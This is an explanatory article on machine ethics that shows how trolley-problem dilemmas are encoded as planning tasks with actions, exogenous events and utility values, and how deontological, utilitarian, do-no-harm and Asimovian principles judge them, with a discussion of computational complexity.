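# Encoding Moral Situations as Actions, Events and World States for Machine Ethics

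## What must a machine be told before it can judge a situation?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make programs that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. In one branch of the field, a person describes a situation in a formal language, stating what the agent (the human or machine making the choice) can do, what will happen anyway, how things stand at the start and what the agent is trying to achieve. A program then applies a moral rule to the description and returns a verdict, usually "permissible" or "impermissible". Researchers often test these programs on the trolley problem, a family of short stories that grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Two of the stories have become standard test cases.

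In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander has no switch but is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a heavy man. If the bystander pushes the man off, his body will stop the trolley, which will kill him but save the five.

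Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, although both acts trade one life for five. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007) lists majority judgments on four more variants. In one, a switch drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and his body stops it. In another, a switch collapses the footbridge itself, the wreckage stops the trolley, and the man on the bridge dies. Most people reject dropping the man and accept collapsing the bridge. Both cases have a switch, a bridge, one dead man and five survivors, so a program that records only the available choices and the number of deaths cannot distinguish them.

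To tell such cases apart, a program needs at least the following:

- where everyone is at the start, and that they are alive;
- what the bystander can do, and what each act changes;
- what the trolley does if nobody interferes;
- what the bystander is trying to achieve;
- which acts and outcomes are bad, and how bad;
- a moral rule that makes use of all this.

The list omits whether the man's death helps to save the five, which is the factor that seems to drive people's judgments. Either a person writes this into the description, or the program works it out from the other items. Much of the argument about how to encode moral situations starts from this choice.

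### Describing a situation to a planner

Most of the vocabulary for such descriptions comes from automated planning, the part of AI in which programs search for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired result. To introduce it, suppose a household robot has a basket of wet washing. It can hang the washing on the line outside, and it can bring the washing in. By two o'clock the sun dries whatever is on the line, and at three rain soaks whatever is still there.

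A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Here it records only where the washing is and whether it is wet, because the modeller has left everything else out. In the initial state the washing is wet and in the basket. Actions are changes the agent can choose to make, such as hanging the washing out or bringing it in. Each action has preconditions (the washing must be on the line before the robot can bring it in) and effects (afterwards it is indoors). The rain and the sun's drying of the washing are exogenous events, which happen without the agent choosing them, when their conditions are met or their time comes. The goal is for the washing to be dry and indoors. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. In this case the robot can hang the washing out in the morning and bring it in between two and three, but if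 it did both an hour later, the washing would end up wet.

The trolley stories fit this pattern. Throwing the switch is an action, the trolley's advance is an exogenous event, and the goal is for the five people to be alive at the end. The dilemma depends on the exogenous event, because without it, doing nothing would leave everyone alive.

But nothing in the package marks a death as bad. A planner with the goal "the five are alive" will return "push the man" as readily as "throw the switch" if it works. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) therefore add a utility function to the planning task, which gives each action and fact a number for how morally good or bad it is. They then check plans against several moral principles. Earlier programs put the moral information somewhere else.

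### Writing the verdict into the case

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their 2007 programs in a form of logic programming, where a program is a set of rules that each state a conclusion and the conditions for it. For every decision open to the bystander, the program follows the rules through to an ending. These are the rules for the ending in which the five survive, first in the switch case and then in the footbridge case:

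```
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).

end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

The arrow means "if", and N is the number of people killed. The label `i_kill` stands for an intentional killing and `ni_kill` for one that is not intentional. A separate rule bans every ending that contains `i_kill`. Among the endings that remain, the last step selects the one with the fewest deaths.

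In the switch case, watching leads to five deaths, and throwing the switch leads to one death, labelled `ni_kill`. The ban rules out neither option, so the program recommends throwing the switch because fewer people die. In the footbridge case, pushing the man leads to an ending with `i_kill`, so the ban rules out pushing him and leaves only watching. When Pereira and Saptawijaya added a heavy rock on the bridge beside the man, the program selected pushing the rock.

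The programs agreed with the majority judgment in all six stories, but this is weak evidence of moral reasoning because the decisive fact was already in the input. Changing only `i_kill` to `ni_kill` in the footbridge rule makes the program recommend pushing the man. The majority judgment is also a somewhat unreliable standard. In the loop case, one of the six, the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley stops only if it hits a heavy man standing on that track. The 2007 paper gives the majority judgment there as "impermissible". Ten years later, the same two researchers cited a study in which 56% of respondents thought diverting the trolley was permissible.

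Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) objected to this approach in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*. The programmer decides what counts as an intentional killing and enters the answer, so the most important reasoning happens outside the program. They argued that because the label is tied to the ending of one particular story, each new story needs a new program, even when it shares most of its features with an old one. The rules also state the link between an act and its results when the program should infer it, which leaves no basis for working out what the agent is responsible for.

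The complaint about new programs is the weakest of these. Pereira and Saptawijaya say they model each case separately, but in a longer journal version of the paper, from 2009, they point out that some variants need only a change of facts, and that a single program can cover a loop track with either a man or a rock on it. Five of the six programs in that version also share nearly the same pair of rules, which count the killing as intentional if a human being stopped the trolley and as not intentional if an inanimate object did. These rules crudely test whether the victim served as a means, and they give the expected answer for the collapsing bridge.

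The rule is crude, though, because it requires that a human being stopped the trolley and that somebody died, but not that they be the same person. If a heavy man stopped the trolley and survived while a passer-by was killed, the rule would still classify this as an intentional killing. The complaint about causes therefore holds, because no part of the program traces how the death came about or what it led to.

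The later *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2017) replaces the labels with a counterfactual test, which reruns the model with an action or effect removed to see whether the outcome changes. One example compares terror bombing, which kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, with tactical bombing, which ends the war by destroying a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilian deaths are removed from the terror bombing model, the war no longer ends, so the deaths were a means. The war still ends without them in the tactical bombing model, so there they were a side effect. A person still has to write the causal rules, but whether the harm is a means or a side effect now follows from those rules.

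### Facts underneath, ethics on top

Berreby and colleagues' remedy was to split the program in two. The lower part is a model of the world that they call "ethics-free". It contains the initial situation, the agent's actions, and the events that occur without the agent's choice, along with the conditions each action or event needs and the effects it has. They wrote this part in an event-based logic, a formalism for recording what events make true or false over time. The upper part contains the ethics, specifying which events are undesirable and which patterns of cause and effect make an action impermissible.

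This division lets one description cover both trolley stories. The scene has a switch, one person on the side track and an onlooker on a bridge, and the agent may either throw the switch or push the onlooker. The program uses the lower part to derive that the push puts the onlooker on the track, that the trolley then hits and kills the onlooker, and that this collision stops the trolley before it reaches the five people on the main track. A general rule in the upper part forbids an action that uses one undesirable event to prevent another. This rules out the push but not the switch, even though no line in the program labels a killing intentional. The facts can also change independently of the rules. When Berreby and colleagues reversed the numbers of people on the main and side tracks, throwing the switch became impermissible because it would now kill more people than it saved.

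Another reason to keep the ethics in a separate part is that researchers don't agree on what should go into it. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the working systems and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits a given domain, or on which technique best implements a given theory. A design can also commit its makers to a theory without their saying so. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. If the rewards depend on the outcomes of actions, the design already leans towards judging actions purely by their consequences. With a separate ethical part, a researcher can apply rival principles to the same facts and see where their verdicts differ. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative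 Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, developed a modular framework of this kind for a variety of ethical theories.

The split still requires a human author. HERA, an earlier project of Lindner's, checks several ethical principles against a model of causes and effects. Nallur points out that a person has to build this model in advance and that the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change. That person also chooses what to include. A trolley model usually lists the people on the tracks and leaves out their families, the passengers and any promises the bystander may have made. These omissions rest on a view about what matters morally. Later sections test how neutral such a model can be.

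### Why the whole plan needs judging

Unlike a bystander at a switch, who makes one choice, a robot at work makes many. Lindner and colleagues explain why checking each action separately fails when the rule is to do whatever has the best results. Such a check forbids any action that makes things worse for the moment, even if something much better depends on it. Suppose a child is locked in a hot car, and a robot can break the window and then lift the child out. If the broken window counts as −1 and the rescue as +10, the whole plan totals +9. But after the first action the total is lower than if the robot had done nothing, so a step-by-step check blocks that action and the robot never rescues the child.

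Looking only a short way ahead can also make a bad option seem better than it is. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, model a diabetic called Hal who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour's house without permission. If he waits for his regular delivery, two hours away, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour. A calculation that stops after one hour therefore gives him a 40% chance of survival, but his chance of living until the delivery is only 16%. Kolker and colleagues say that most existing machine ethics systems pick whichever action looks best immediately.

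How much the whole plan matters depends on the moral principle. Consequence-based principles judge a plan by how good its results are, while duty-based principles judge the acts themselves, whatever their results. The doctrine of double effect permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a good aim, if the good is great enough, but never as the aim or the means.

A duty-based check can safely assess a plan one action at a time, and the version that Lindner and colleagues use does this. A double-effect check must also consider later events, because whether a harm was a means depends on what came after it. In the footbridge case, the push comes first, then the man's death, then the rescue of the five, so a check that stopped at the push would have no death to classify.

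## How is a moral dilemma written as a planning task?

To judge a whole plan, a program needs a description that it can run from start to finish. Lindner and colleagues start from SAS+, an existing formalism for planning tasks, and extend it with conditional effects, exogenous events and the utility function. Their first version, presented at a workshop in 2018, already included the formalism and the switch case. The same three researchers followed it with a journal article, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, in 2020 (*Felix Lindner Publications*).

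### The parts of the task

A planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩, where V is the set of variables, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and s⋆ is the goal.

Each variable has a short list of possible values and takes exactly one of them at a time. In the switch case, the variable `tram` can be `start`, `l` or `r`, for a trolley that is before the junction, on the left track or on the right track. Because `tram` has only one value at a time, the modeller doesn't need a separate rule to prevent the trolley from being on both tracks at once. The switch case has one variable with three values and three variables with two values each, which makes 24 possible states. Many of these can't occur. For example, nobody can be dead while the trolley is still at `start`.

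The initial state has to specify whether each fact is true or false, but the goal can leave facts open. In both trolley cases, the goal is only that the five people are alive, so a state in which the one man has died also satisfies it.

The 2018 workshop paper illustrates preconditions and effects with a robot that serves tea. Announcing tea makes Bob and Alice want some, and the robot can then serve each of them. Serving Bob has the precondition that Bob wants tea and the effect that he has it. If the robot tries to serve Bob before the announcement, the precondition fails, which makes the whole sequence invalid under the ordinary rules.

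Effects can have conditions of their own. If an effect's condition fails, the action still goes ahead, but that effect doesn't occur. For instance, pulling the lever moves it left if it was on the right, and right if it was on the left. The program checks both conditions against the state before the pull. If it applied the first effect before checking the second condition, the lever could go left and straight back. If two effects would give the same variable different values, the formalism requires that their conditions can't both be true, so that no action produces a contradiction.

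In a planning language where only the agent's actions change the world, a runaway trolley would not move on its own. Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, criticize one version of PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, the common input language of planning programs) for a similar limitation. Its treatment of continuous change gave the planning agent control over all change in the world. Their extension, PDDL+, adds events triggered by the state of the world. In one of their examples, about a solar-powered planetary lander, an event called `daybreak` turns night into day when a clock variable reaches zero.

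Lindner and colleagues divide the set A in the same way, into endogenous actions, which the agent chooses, and exogenous actions, their term for exogenous events. Each exogenous action has a timetable, a set of time points at which it occurs if its precondition holds. The timetable fixes when an event happens, but its result can still vary because events, like actions, have conditional effects. For example, the trolley advances at its scheduled times whatever the bystander does, but the lever determines where it goes.

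The agent can also always take the empty action, written ε, which has no precondition and no effect. It represents doing nothing for one step. Without it, the model could not describe a bystander who waits or never acts.

The utility function, u, is added to these four parts. It assigns negative numbers to what is morally bad, zero to what is indifferent and positive numbers to what is good. Events get no number, so the trolley's advance is neither good nor bad in itself, although the deaths it causes are bad.

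The program calculates the value of an outcome by adding up the numbers attached to all the facts in the final state. It leaves out the numbers attached to actions and any facts that were true only earlier in the plan. If a robot injures someone and the injury heals before the plan ends, the total is the same as if the injury had never happened. A modeller who thinks the injury should count has to add a fact such as "someone was injured", which becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

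### How a run unfolds

A run proceeds in steps. The program applies the agent's action and then every event that is due, and the result is the next state:

sᵢ₊₁ = Δexo(sᵢ[aᵢ])

Here sᵢ[aᵢ] is the state after the agent's action aᵢ, and Δexo stands for applying the events that are due. Counting starts at zero, so the first action is a₀ and leads to state s₁. An event with time point 1 happens right after this first action. By assumption, no event is due in the initial state, so the agent always moves first. If the bystander in a trolley case moved second, the trolley would already be past the junction.

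An event must happen if its time has come, its precondition holds and it would change something. The agent can't cancel it and can only change the facts its effects depend on. When several events are due at once, the formalism assumes that they don't interfere with one another, so their order makes no difference.

Plans list only what the agent does, so they may be shorter than the timetable. A plan with one pull of the lever would end before the trolley hit anybody, and all six people would be alive in its final state. The program therefore adds empty actions to the end of a short plan until the number of its last action equals the latest time point of any event. Because action a₂ leads to state s₃, this adds one more step than the events need, and nothing happens in the last step of either trolley case.

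An ordinary planner needs a workaround to follow such a timetable. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, provides one for Fast Downward, an existing planning program. It encodes the event as a zero-cost action and sets the preconditions so that no other action is possible at the event's time, which forces the planner to select it. A `wait` action represents ε, and the goal requires the clock to have passed the last event, so the planner can't avoid a disaster by ending the plan early. This approach allows at most one event per time step, and the agent can't act in that step.

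### The switch case

This is the whole switch case as Lindner and colleagues encode it, with their symbols put into words:

```
variables  man:   alive or dead
           men:   alive or dead
           tram:  start, l or r
           lever: l or r

action     pull
             if lever = l, then lever becomes r
             if lever = r, then lever becomes l

event      advance, at times 1 and 2
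             if tram = start and lever = r, then tram becomes r
             if tram = start and lever = l, then tram becomes l
             if tram = r, then men becomes dead
             if tram = l, then man becomes dead

start      man = alive, men = alive, tram = start, lever = r
goal       men = alive

values     man = alive:  1     man = dead: -1
           men = alive:  5     men = dead: -5
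           pull and all other facts: 0
```

The variable `man` stands for the one person on the left track. A single variable, `men`, covers the five on the right, so they all live or all die. The action `pull` has no precondition, and its only effect is to move the lever.

The event `advance` causes all the harm. Its first two lines move the trolley from the start onto whichever track the lever selects, and its last two lines kill whoever is on the track it has reached. As with actions, the program checks every condition before it makes any change, so the trolley enters a track at time 1 and hits someone at time 2. In the start lines, everyone is alive and the lever is set towards the five.

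The table follows the two runs. In the first the bystander pulls the lever at once, and in the second the bystander does nothing.

| Run | State | What has just happened | man | men | tram | lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | s₀ | Nothing yet | alive | alive | start | r |
| Pull | s₁ | `pull`, then `advance` | alive | alive | l | l |
| Pull | s₂ | ε, then `advance` | dead | alive | l | l |
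| Pull | s₃ | ε | dead | alive | l | l |
| No action | s₁ | ε, then `advance` | alive | alive | r | r |
| No action | s₂ | ε, then `advance` | alive | dead | r | r |
| No action | s₃ | ε | alive | dead | r | r |

If the bystander pulls the lever, the final state contains one dead man (−1) and five living people (+5), for a total of 4. If the bystander does nothing, the final state contains one living man (+1) and five dead people (−5), for a total of −4. The positions of the trolley and the lever add nothing to either total.

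Doing nothing also fails to reach the goal, which the formalism's strict definition requires of a plan. Lindner and colleagues still call it "the empty plan" and judge it like any other plan.

Under the same rules, suppose the bystander hesitates, so that the first action is ε and the second is `pull`. At time 1 the lever is still on the right, and the trolley goes right. The bystander then moves the lever to the left, but the outcome at time 2 depends only on where the trolley is, so the five die. The deadline for pulling the lever follows from the order of the steps and the conditions on `advance`, and the model doesn't state it explicitly.

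A deadline that arises in this way depends on how the modeller numbers the time points. *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, the guide to a software tool based on a 2020 paper by Lindner, numbers each event by the action it follows, counting from zero. An event straight after the first action is therefore numbered 0 in the guide but 1 in the 2019 paper. Copying that paper's times 1 and 2 into the tool unchanged would give the bystander an extra turn in which to save the five.

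*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) gives a later version of the switch case that has no events. Every variable is true or false, and `5willdie` is true in the initial state. The action `pull` makes `5willdie` false and `1willdie` true, while the other action, `refrain`, changes neither. Either action marks the task as done, which is the only goal. The numbers for the deaths are the same as before, and so are the results: 4 for pulling and −4 for refraining.

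This encoding is much shorter and is enough to compare two options, but it leaves out the trolley and therefore the deadline. An agent could refrain first, pull the lever afterwards and still save the five. The initial states also have different values. In the 2019 encoding, the initial state is worth 6 because all six people are alive, and pulling the lever lowers the total to 4. In the 2022 encoding, it is worth −4 because the five are already counted as lost, and pulling the lever raises the total to 4. A principle that compares only final states gives the same answer for both encodings, but one that compares the final state with the initial state would treat pulling the lever as a loss in the 2019 encoding and a gain in the 2022 encoding.

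### The footbridge case

The footbridge encoding is smaller:

```
variables  man: onBridge or deadOnTrack
           men: alive or dead

action     push
             possible only if man = onBridge
             man becomes deadOnTrack

event      advance, at time 1
             if man = onBridge, then men becomes dead

start      man = onBridge, men = alive
goal       men = alive

values     push: -1
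           man = onBridge:  1     man = deadOnTrack: -1
           men = alive:     5     men = dead:        -5
```

Here `man` is the heavy man on the bridge, and his two values combine where he is with whether he is alive. This time the action has a real precondition, since the bystander can push him only while he is on the bridge. The effect of `push` takes in the fall, the collision and the death all at once, so in the model the man is dead before the trolley moves. (Other encodings separate these stages.)

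The event `advance` represents the trolley's whole journey, and no variable records where the trolley is. The event is defined in one line, which means that the trolley kills the five unless the man's body is in the way. The case has only two variables, each with two values, so it has four possible states.

| Run | State | What has just happened | man | men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | s₀ | Nothing yet | onBridge | alive |
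| Push | s₁ | `push`; `advance` changes nothing | deadOnTrack | alive |
| Push | s₂ | ε | deadOnTrack | alive |
| No action | s₁ | ε, then `advance` | onBridge | dead |
| No action | s₂ | ε | onBridge | dead |

After the push, the final state is worth −1 for the dead man and +5 for the five survivors, which makes 4. Without the push, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. The sum covers only facts, so it leaves out the −1 for the action `push`. Including it would lower the total for pushing from 4 to 3, which is still far above −4.

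Lindner and colleagues treat each dilemma as having two outcomes, one from acting at once and the other from not acting. Their rules allow another outcome on the footbridge. If the bystander waits one step, the trolley kills the five, but the man is still on the bridge and the bystander can still push him. Pushing him then leaves all six people dead, with a total of −6. This outcome is worse than the other two, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It also shows that a model can permit conduct its makers weren't thinking about, and that a planner searching every sequence of actions would find it.

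The totals are therefore 4 for acting and −4 for not acting in both the switch and footbridge cases. Like a count of deaths, these totals don't distinguish the two cases, so a principle that gives them different verdicts must depend on some other part of the model.

The two encodings differ in two ways on which a principle could base different verdicts. One is the number assigned to the action, which is 0 for `pull` and −1 for `push`. The modeller enters this number by hand, much as Pereira and Saptawijaya entered the label for an intentional killing in their early programs. Changing the number does not affect what happens in the story.

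The two cases also differ in their conditions. In the switch case, the trolley's movement results in the man's death, but no action or event has the state of `man` as a condition, so nothing later depends on his death. In the footbridge case, `advance` kills the five only if `man` is `onBridge`, so their survival depends directly on what has happened to him. The encoding doesn't label his death a means to saving them, but it contains the information a program needs to test for this.

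### Running a plan again with a piece missing

A counterfactual test can detect such a dependence. In this formalism, the program either replaces an action with ε or keeps the action and deletes one of its effects. If it deletes the effect of `push`, the bystander still pushes, but the man stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five at time 1.

Under the ordinary rules, a single inapplicable action makes the entire sequence invalid. Many of these reruns would be invalid, because when the agent leaves out one action, the precondition of a later action may no longer hold. The program would then have no final state to compare with the original. Lindner and colleagues therefore change the rule for reruns so that the program skips any action that is no longer applicable and continues with the next.

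For example, the tea-serving robot's plan is to announce tea, serve Bob and then serve Alice. If the program deletes one effect of the announcement, so that Bob no longer wants tea, serving Bob becomes impossible and the program skips it. It still serves Alice, because that action remains possible. At the end Alice has tea and Bob doesn't, which is a sensible answer to what would have happened if Bob hadn't wanted any.

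However, the formula for this rule sets the next state equal to the current one whenever the program skips an action. Taken literally, the formula also skips any event due in that step. This flaw doesn't affect either trolley case, because the bystander's one action is always possible at the start.

A small change to the switch case does expose it. Suppose the bystander has to unlock the lever before pulling it, and the trolley advances at times 2 and 3 to allow for this. The plan "unlock, pull" sends the trolley left and kills the one man. When the program reruns the plan without the unlocking, the pull is impossible, so the program skips it. Under the literal formula, the trolley's move at time 2 disappears as well. The trolley enters the right track only at time 3, which is its last scheduled move, so it never reaches the five, and all six people survive. Comparing the two runs would lead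 to the conclusion that unlocking the lever killed one man and saved nobody, when it actually saved five.

Benninger avoids this by replacing the inapplicable action with ε. The agent does nothing in that step, but time passes and the events that are due still occur. The locked-lever example then gives the right result, with the trolley moving at time 2 and killing the five at time 3. Lindner and colleagues probably meant this too, since two of them supervised the project and Benninger cites their 2018 paper as the source of the rule.

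Even with this repair, the result of a rerun can depend on how the modeller writes the actions. Benninger tested the program on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a grid. In this version, a train crosses the grid at set times and crashes if a crate is on the track. In one plan, the player moves right twice and then pushes a crate up onto its goal, while another crate is on the track and the train is due at the third step.

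If the player waits instead of making the first move, they should end up one square further to the left, and the push would then shift the other crate off the track and prevent the crash. But Fast Downward converts "move right" into a separate action for every pair of neighbouring squares, so the second action in the plan is really "move right from the second square to the third". The player is still on the first square and can't do that, so the program skips the move. It also skips the push, because that action specifies squares where the player and the crate no longer are. The rerun therefore fails to show that the crash was avoidable, and a program that relies on it may approve a plan it should have rejected.

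Benninger's remedy was to use conditional effects. A single "move right" action moves the player one square to the right from wherever the player is, and a single "push" works the same way. These actions stay applicable when something earlier in the plan changes, much as `pull` works from either position of the lever. With the rewritten puzzle, the program found a plan that avoided the crash. But Fast Downward took 32.9 seconds to translate this puzzle into its internal format, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original, and Benninger went back to the original for the main tests.

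## How is a plan checked against a moral principle?

Once a program can run a plan, and rerun it with actions left out, it can treat a moral principle as a condition on the results. Lindner and colleagues define several such principles. Four of them do not depend on the agent's goal: the deontological, utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles. Here, a harm is any fact with a negative value, such as `man = dead`.

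### Four principles

The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. For a plan π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩, the condition is:

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in π

The check needs only the list of actions and their values. The program doesn't have to run the plan, so the initial state, the events and the number of deaths don't affect the result. This version reduces duty-based ethics to the sign of one number per action. If the modeller changed the value of `push` from −1 to 0, pushing the man would become permissible.

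The utilitarian principle permits a plan if the agent could not have reached a better state:

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

Here sₙ is the plan's final state, and u(s) is the sum of the values of the facts in state s. The check depends on those values and on the initial state, the actions and the events, which together determine the states the agent can reach. It does not use the values of actions.

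Taken literally, this condition would forbid every course of action in both trolley cases, because the initial state is worth 6 and no course of action ends in a state worth more than 4. Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the outcomes of acting at once and of not acting, because the trolley will advance anyway. "Reachable" must therefore mean reachable after all the scheduled events have happened.

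The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if leaving out parts of it would not have avoided any harm in its final state. Formally, for every fact v = d:

if v = d holds in sₙ and u(v = d) < 0, then v = d also holds in the final state of every π′

Each π′ is a version of π in which the empty action ε replaces some subset of the actions. The check uses the initial state, the actions, the events and the values of facts, but only the sign of each value matters, so a scratch counts as much as a death. In the earlier example of the child in the hot car, the principle forbids the rescue because the broken window has a negative value and would have stayed whole if the robot had not acted.

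The Asimovian principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots both to harm people and to let them come to harm through inaction. Its condition, again for every fact v = d, is:

if v = d holds in sₙ and u(v = d) < 0, then no alternative plan π′ ends in a state where v = d is false

The Asimovian check uses the same parts of the model as the do-no-harm check, but it compares the plan with everything else the agent could have done rather than only with cut-down versions of the plan.

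"Plan" must be used loosely here, so that an alternative is any sequence of actions the agent can carry out, whether or not it reaches the goal. If alternatives had to reach the goal, pulling the lever would be permissible, since every sequence that saves the five kills the one man. Lindner and colleagues say that pulling it is impermissible.

None of the four conditions refers to the agent's goal, so a bystander who pulls the lever to kill the one man gets the same verdict as a bystander who pulls it to save the five. The goal does matter under Lindner and colleagues' other two principles, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect, because their verdicts depend on whether a harm was a means to that goal.

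### The verdicts

| Principle | Switch: pull | Switch: do nothing | Footbridge: push | Footbridge: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |

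The utilitarian verdicts follow from the totals of 4 for acting and −4 for not acting. Pulling and pushing both fail do-no-harm because the one man would have lived if the bystander had left out the plan's only action. Doing nothing passes this test in any model because there is no action to leave out.

Of the four principles, only the deontological one gives different verdicts on pulling and pushing, and it does so because the modeller gave `push` a negative value. None of the four derives the majority judgment from how the man's death is connected to the rescue.

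Two principles can also give the same verdict for different reasons. Lindner and colleagues point out in the workshop version of their paper that a deontological program rejects pushing because pushing someone is wrong, while a do-no-harm program rejects it because it causes a death. A user who sees only "impermissible" can't tell which principle the program applied or predict its verdict on the next case.

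Krarup and colleagues tested whether a short explanation helps people predict a robot's verdicts. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the switch case, with a reason based on one principle, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. Participants who had read a utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read a deontological or do-no-harm reason. The deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would forbid pushing, participants had to supply the judgment that pushing a person is inherently bad, which the modeller enters as −1.

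### Why the Asimovian principle permits nothing here

If the bystander pulls the lever, the one man dies, and if the bystander does nothing, the five die. Either way, those who die would have lived under the other plan. The principle applies to each harm separately, so a different alternative can count against each plan. An alternative can count against a plan even if it also leads to harm, as both do here. The footbridge case works the same way.

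Harm that nobody can prevent does not make a plan impermissible. If the lever were jammed, the five would die whatever the bystander did, so doing nothing would be permissible. The principle leaves no permissible plan only when the agent can avoid each harm but not all of them together, which is what makes these cases dilemmas. The other three principles always permit at least one plan. A deontological or do-no-harm agent can do nothing, and a utilitarian agent can choose whichever outcome has the highest total utility.

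Every plan that the Asimovian principle permits is also permissible under do-no-harm. If such a plan's final state contains no harm, the plan passes do-no-harm. If it does contain a harm, no sequence of actions open to the agent would have avoided it. Those sequences include the plan with some of its actions left out, so omitting actions would not have avoided the harm either, and the plan passes do-no-harm.

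The proof assumes that a rerun is something the agent could have done, so it works only with Benninger's repair to the rule for skipped actions. The converse of the result is false, because doing nothing passes do-no-harm but fails the Asimovian test in both trolley cases.

### Why one action at a time is not enough

The do-no-harm condition refers to every subset of a plan's actions. Testing the actions one by one would be much quicker, but it can miss harm that the agent could easily have avoided.

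Suppose a robot looks after an aquarium in which the fish have an infection that will kill them by evening. The robot treats the infection and then pours in two doses of cleaning fluid, either of which is enough to kill the fish. By evening the fish are dead. The three actions give eight versions of the plan:

| Actions left out | Versions | Fish in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | dead |
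| The treatment | 1 | dead |
| One dose | 2 | dead |
| The treatment and one dose | 2 | dead |
| Both doses | 1 | alive |
| All three | 1 | dead |

A program that left out one action at a time would find the fish dead in every rerun and approve the plan. The death is overdetermined, meaning that either dose alone would have been enough to cause it. Comparing the full plan with doing nothing also misses the harm, because the infection kills the fish if it isn't treated. The program detects the avoidable harm only when it keeps the treatment and leaves out both doses.

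Lindner and colleagues give a related reason for using subsets. A plan might remove an existing harm with one action and bring it back with a later one. This plan fails because the agent could have stopped after the first action, even though it leaves things no worse than it found them. They contrast this with a 1994 proposal by Weld and Etzioni, which accepts a harm at the end of a plan if the harm already existed at the start.

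Checking every version takes more work for longer plans, because each extra action doubles the number of versions. A plan of ten actions has 1,024 versions, and a plan of 22 has 4,194,304.

### How hard the checks are

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this kind of growth with a salad bar. Someone who picks every ingredient that tastes good on its own has to check each one only once. But some good ingredients taste terrible together, so finding the best salad can mean considering every combination. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second.

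Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case work grows as the input gets larger. A method runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n or n². The deontological check is well within this limit because the program looks at each action once.

The question "Is this plan permissible under do-no-harm?" belongs to the class co-NP. This means that a correct "no" has a short proof that a program can confirm in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. In the class NP, a correct "yes" has such a proof. The proof that the aquarium plan is impermissible names the harm and the two doses, and a program can confirm it with one rerun. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for showing that a plan is permissible, so a program may have to check every subset.

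Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this check would give one for every problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their proof disguises a logic puzzle, known as 3SAT, as a plan. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. In the plan, one action turns on each switch, so leaving out an action leaves that switch off. Further actions test the conditions. If all of them hold, the next action removes a harm, and the final action brings it back. Without the final action, the harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast do-no-harm check would also solve the puzzle fast. (As printed,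 the action meant to remove the harm sets the variable to its harmful value, so no version of the plan could avoid the harm. Changing one symbol repairs the proof.)

The do-no-instrumental-harm check is also co-NP-complete. It goes through subsets of effects, rather than the subsets of actions used in the do-no-harm check. The double-effect principle includes the do-no-instrumental-harm check, and its other conditions are quick to test, so checking it is co-NP-complete too.

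The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP, and researchers generally believe it also contains harder problems.

These two checks are harder because the alternative can be any sequence of actions, and it may be far longer than the plan. Under do-no-harm, every alternative is a cut-down version of a plan that the program already has. Thirty variables with two values each allow more than a billion states, and the only route to a better outcome might pass through a large share of them, which could make it too long to serve as a short proof that the plan is impermissible. Stenseke shows that the alternatives multiply quickly even when the agent can use each action only once. Four actions can form 64 different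 sequences, and ten can form almost ten million.

A utilitarian checker can also solve ordinary planning problems. For example, to find out whether a robot can get a crate out of a maze, we can add two tokens to the model, each worth 1, and give everything else a value of 0. The robot can take one token at any time but can take the other only once the crate is out. We then check the plan of taking the first token and stopping, which scores 1. This plan is impermissible if the robot can get the crate out, because it could then score 2 by taking both tokens, and permissible otherwise.

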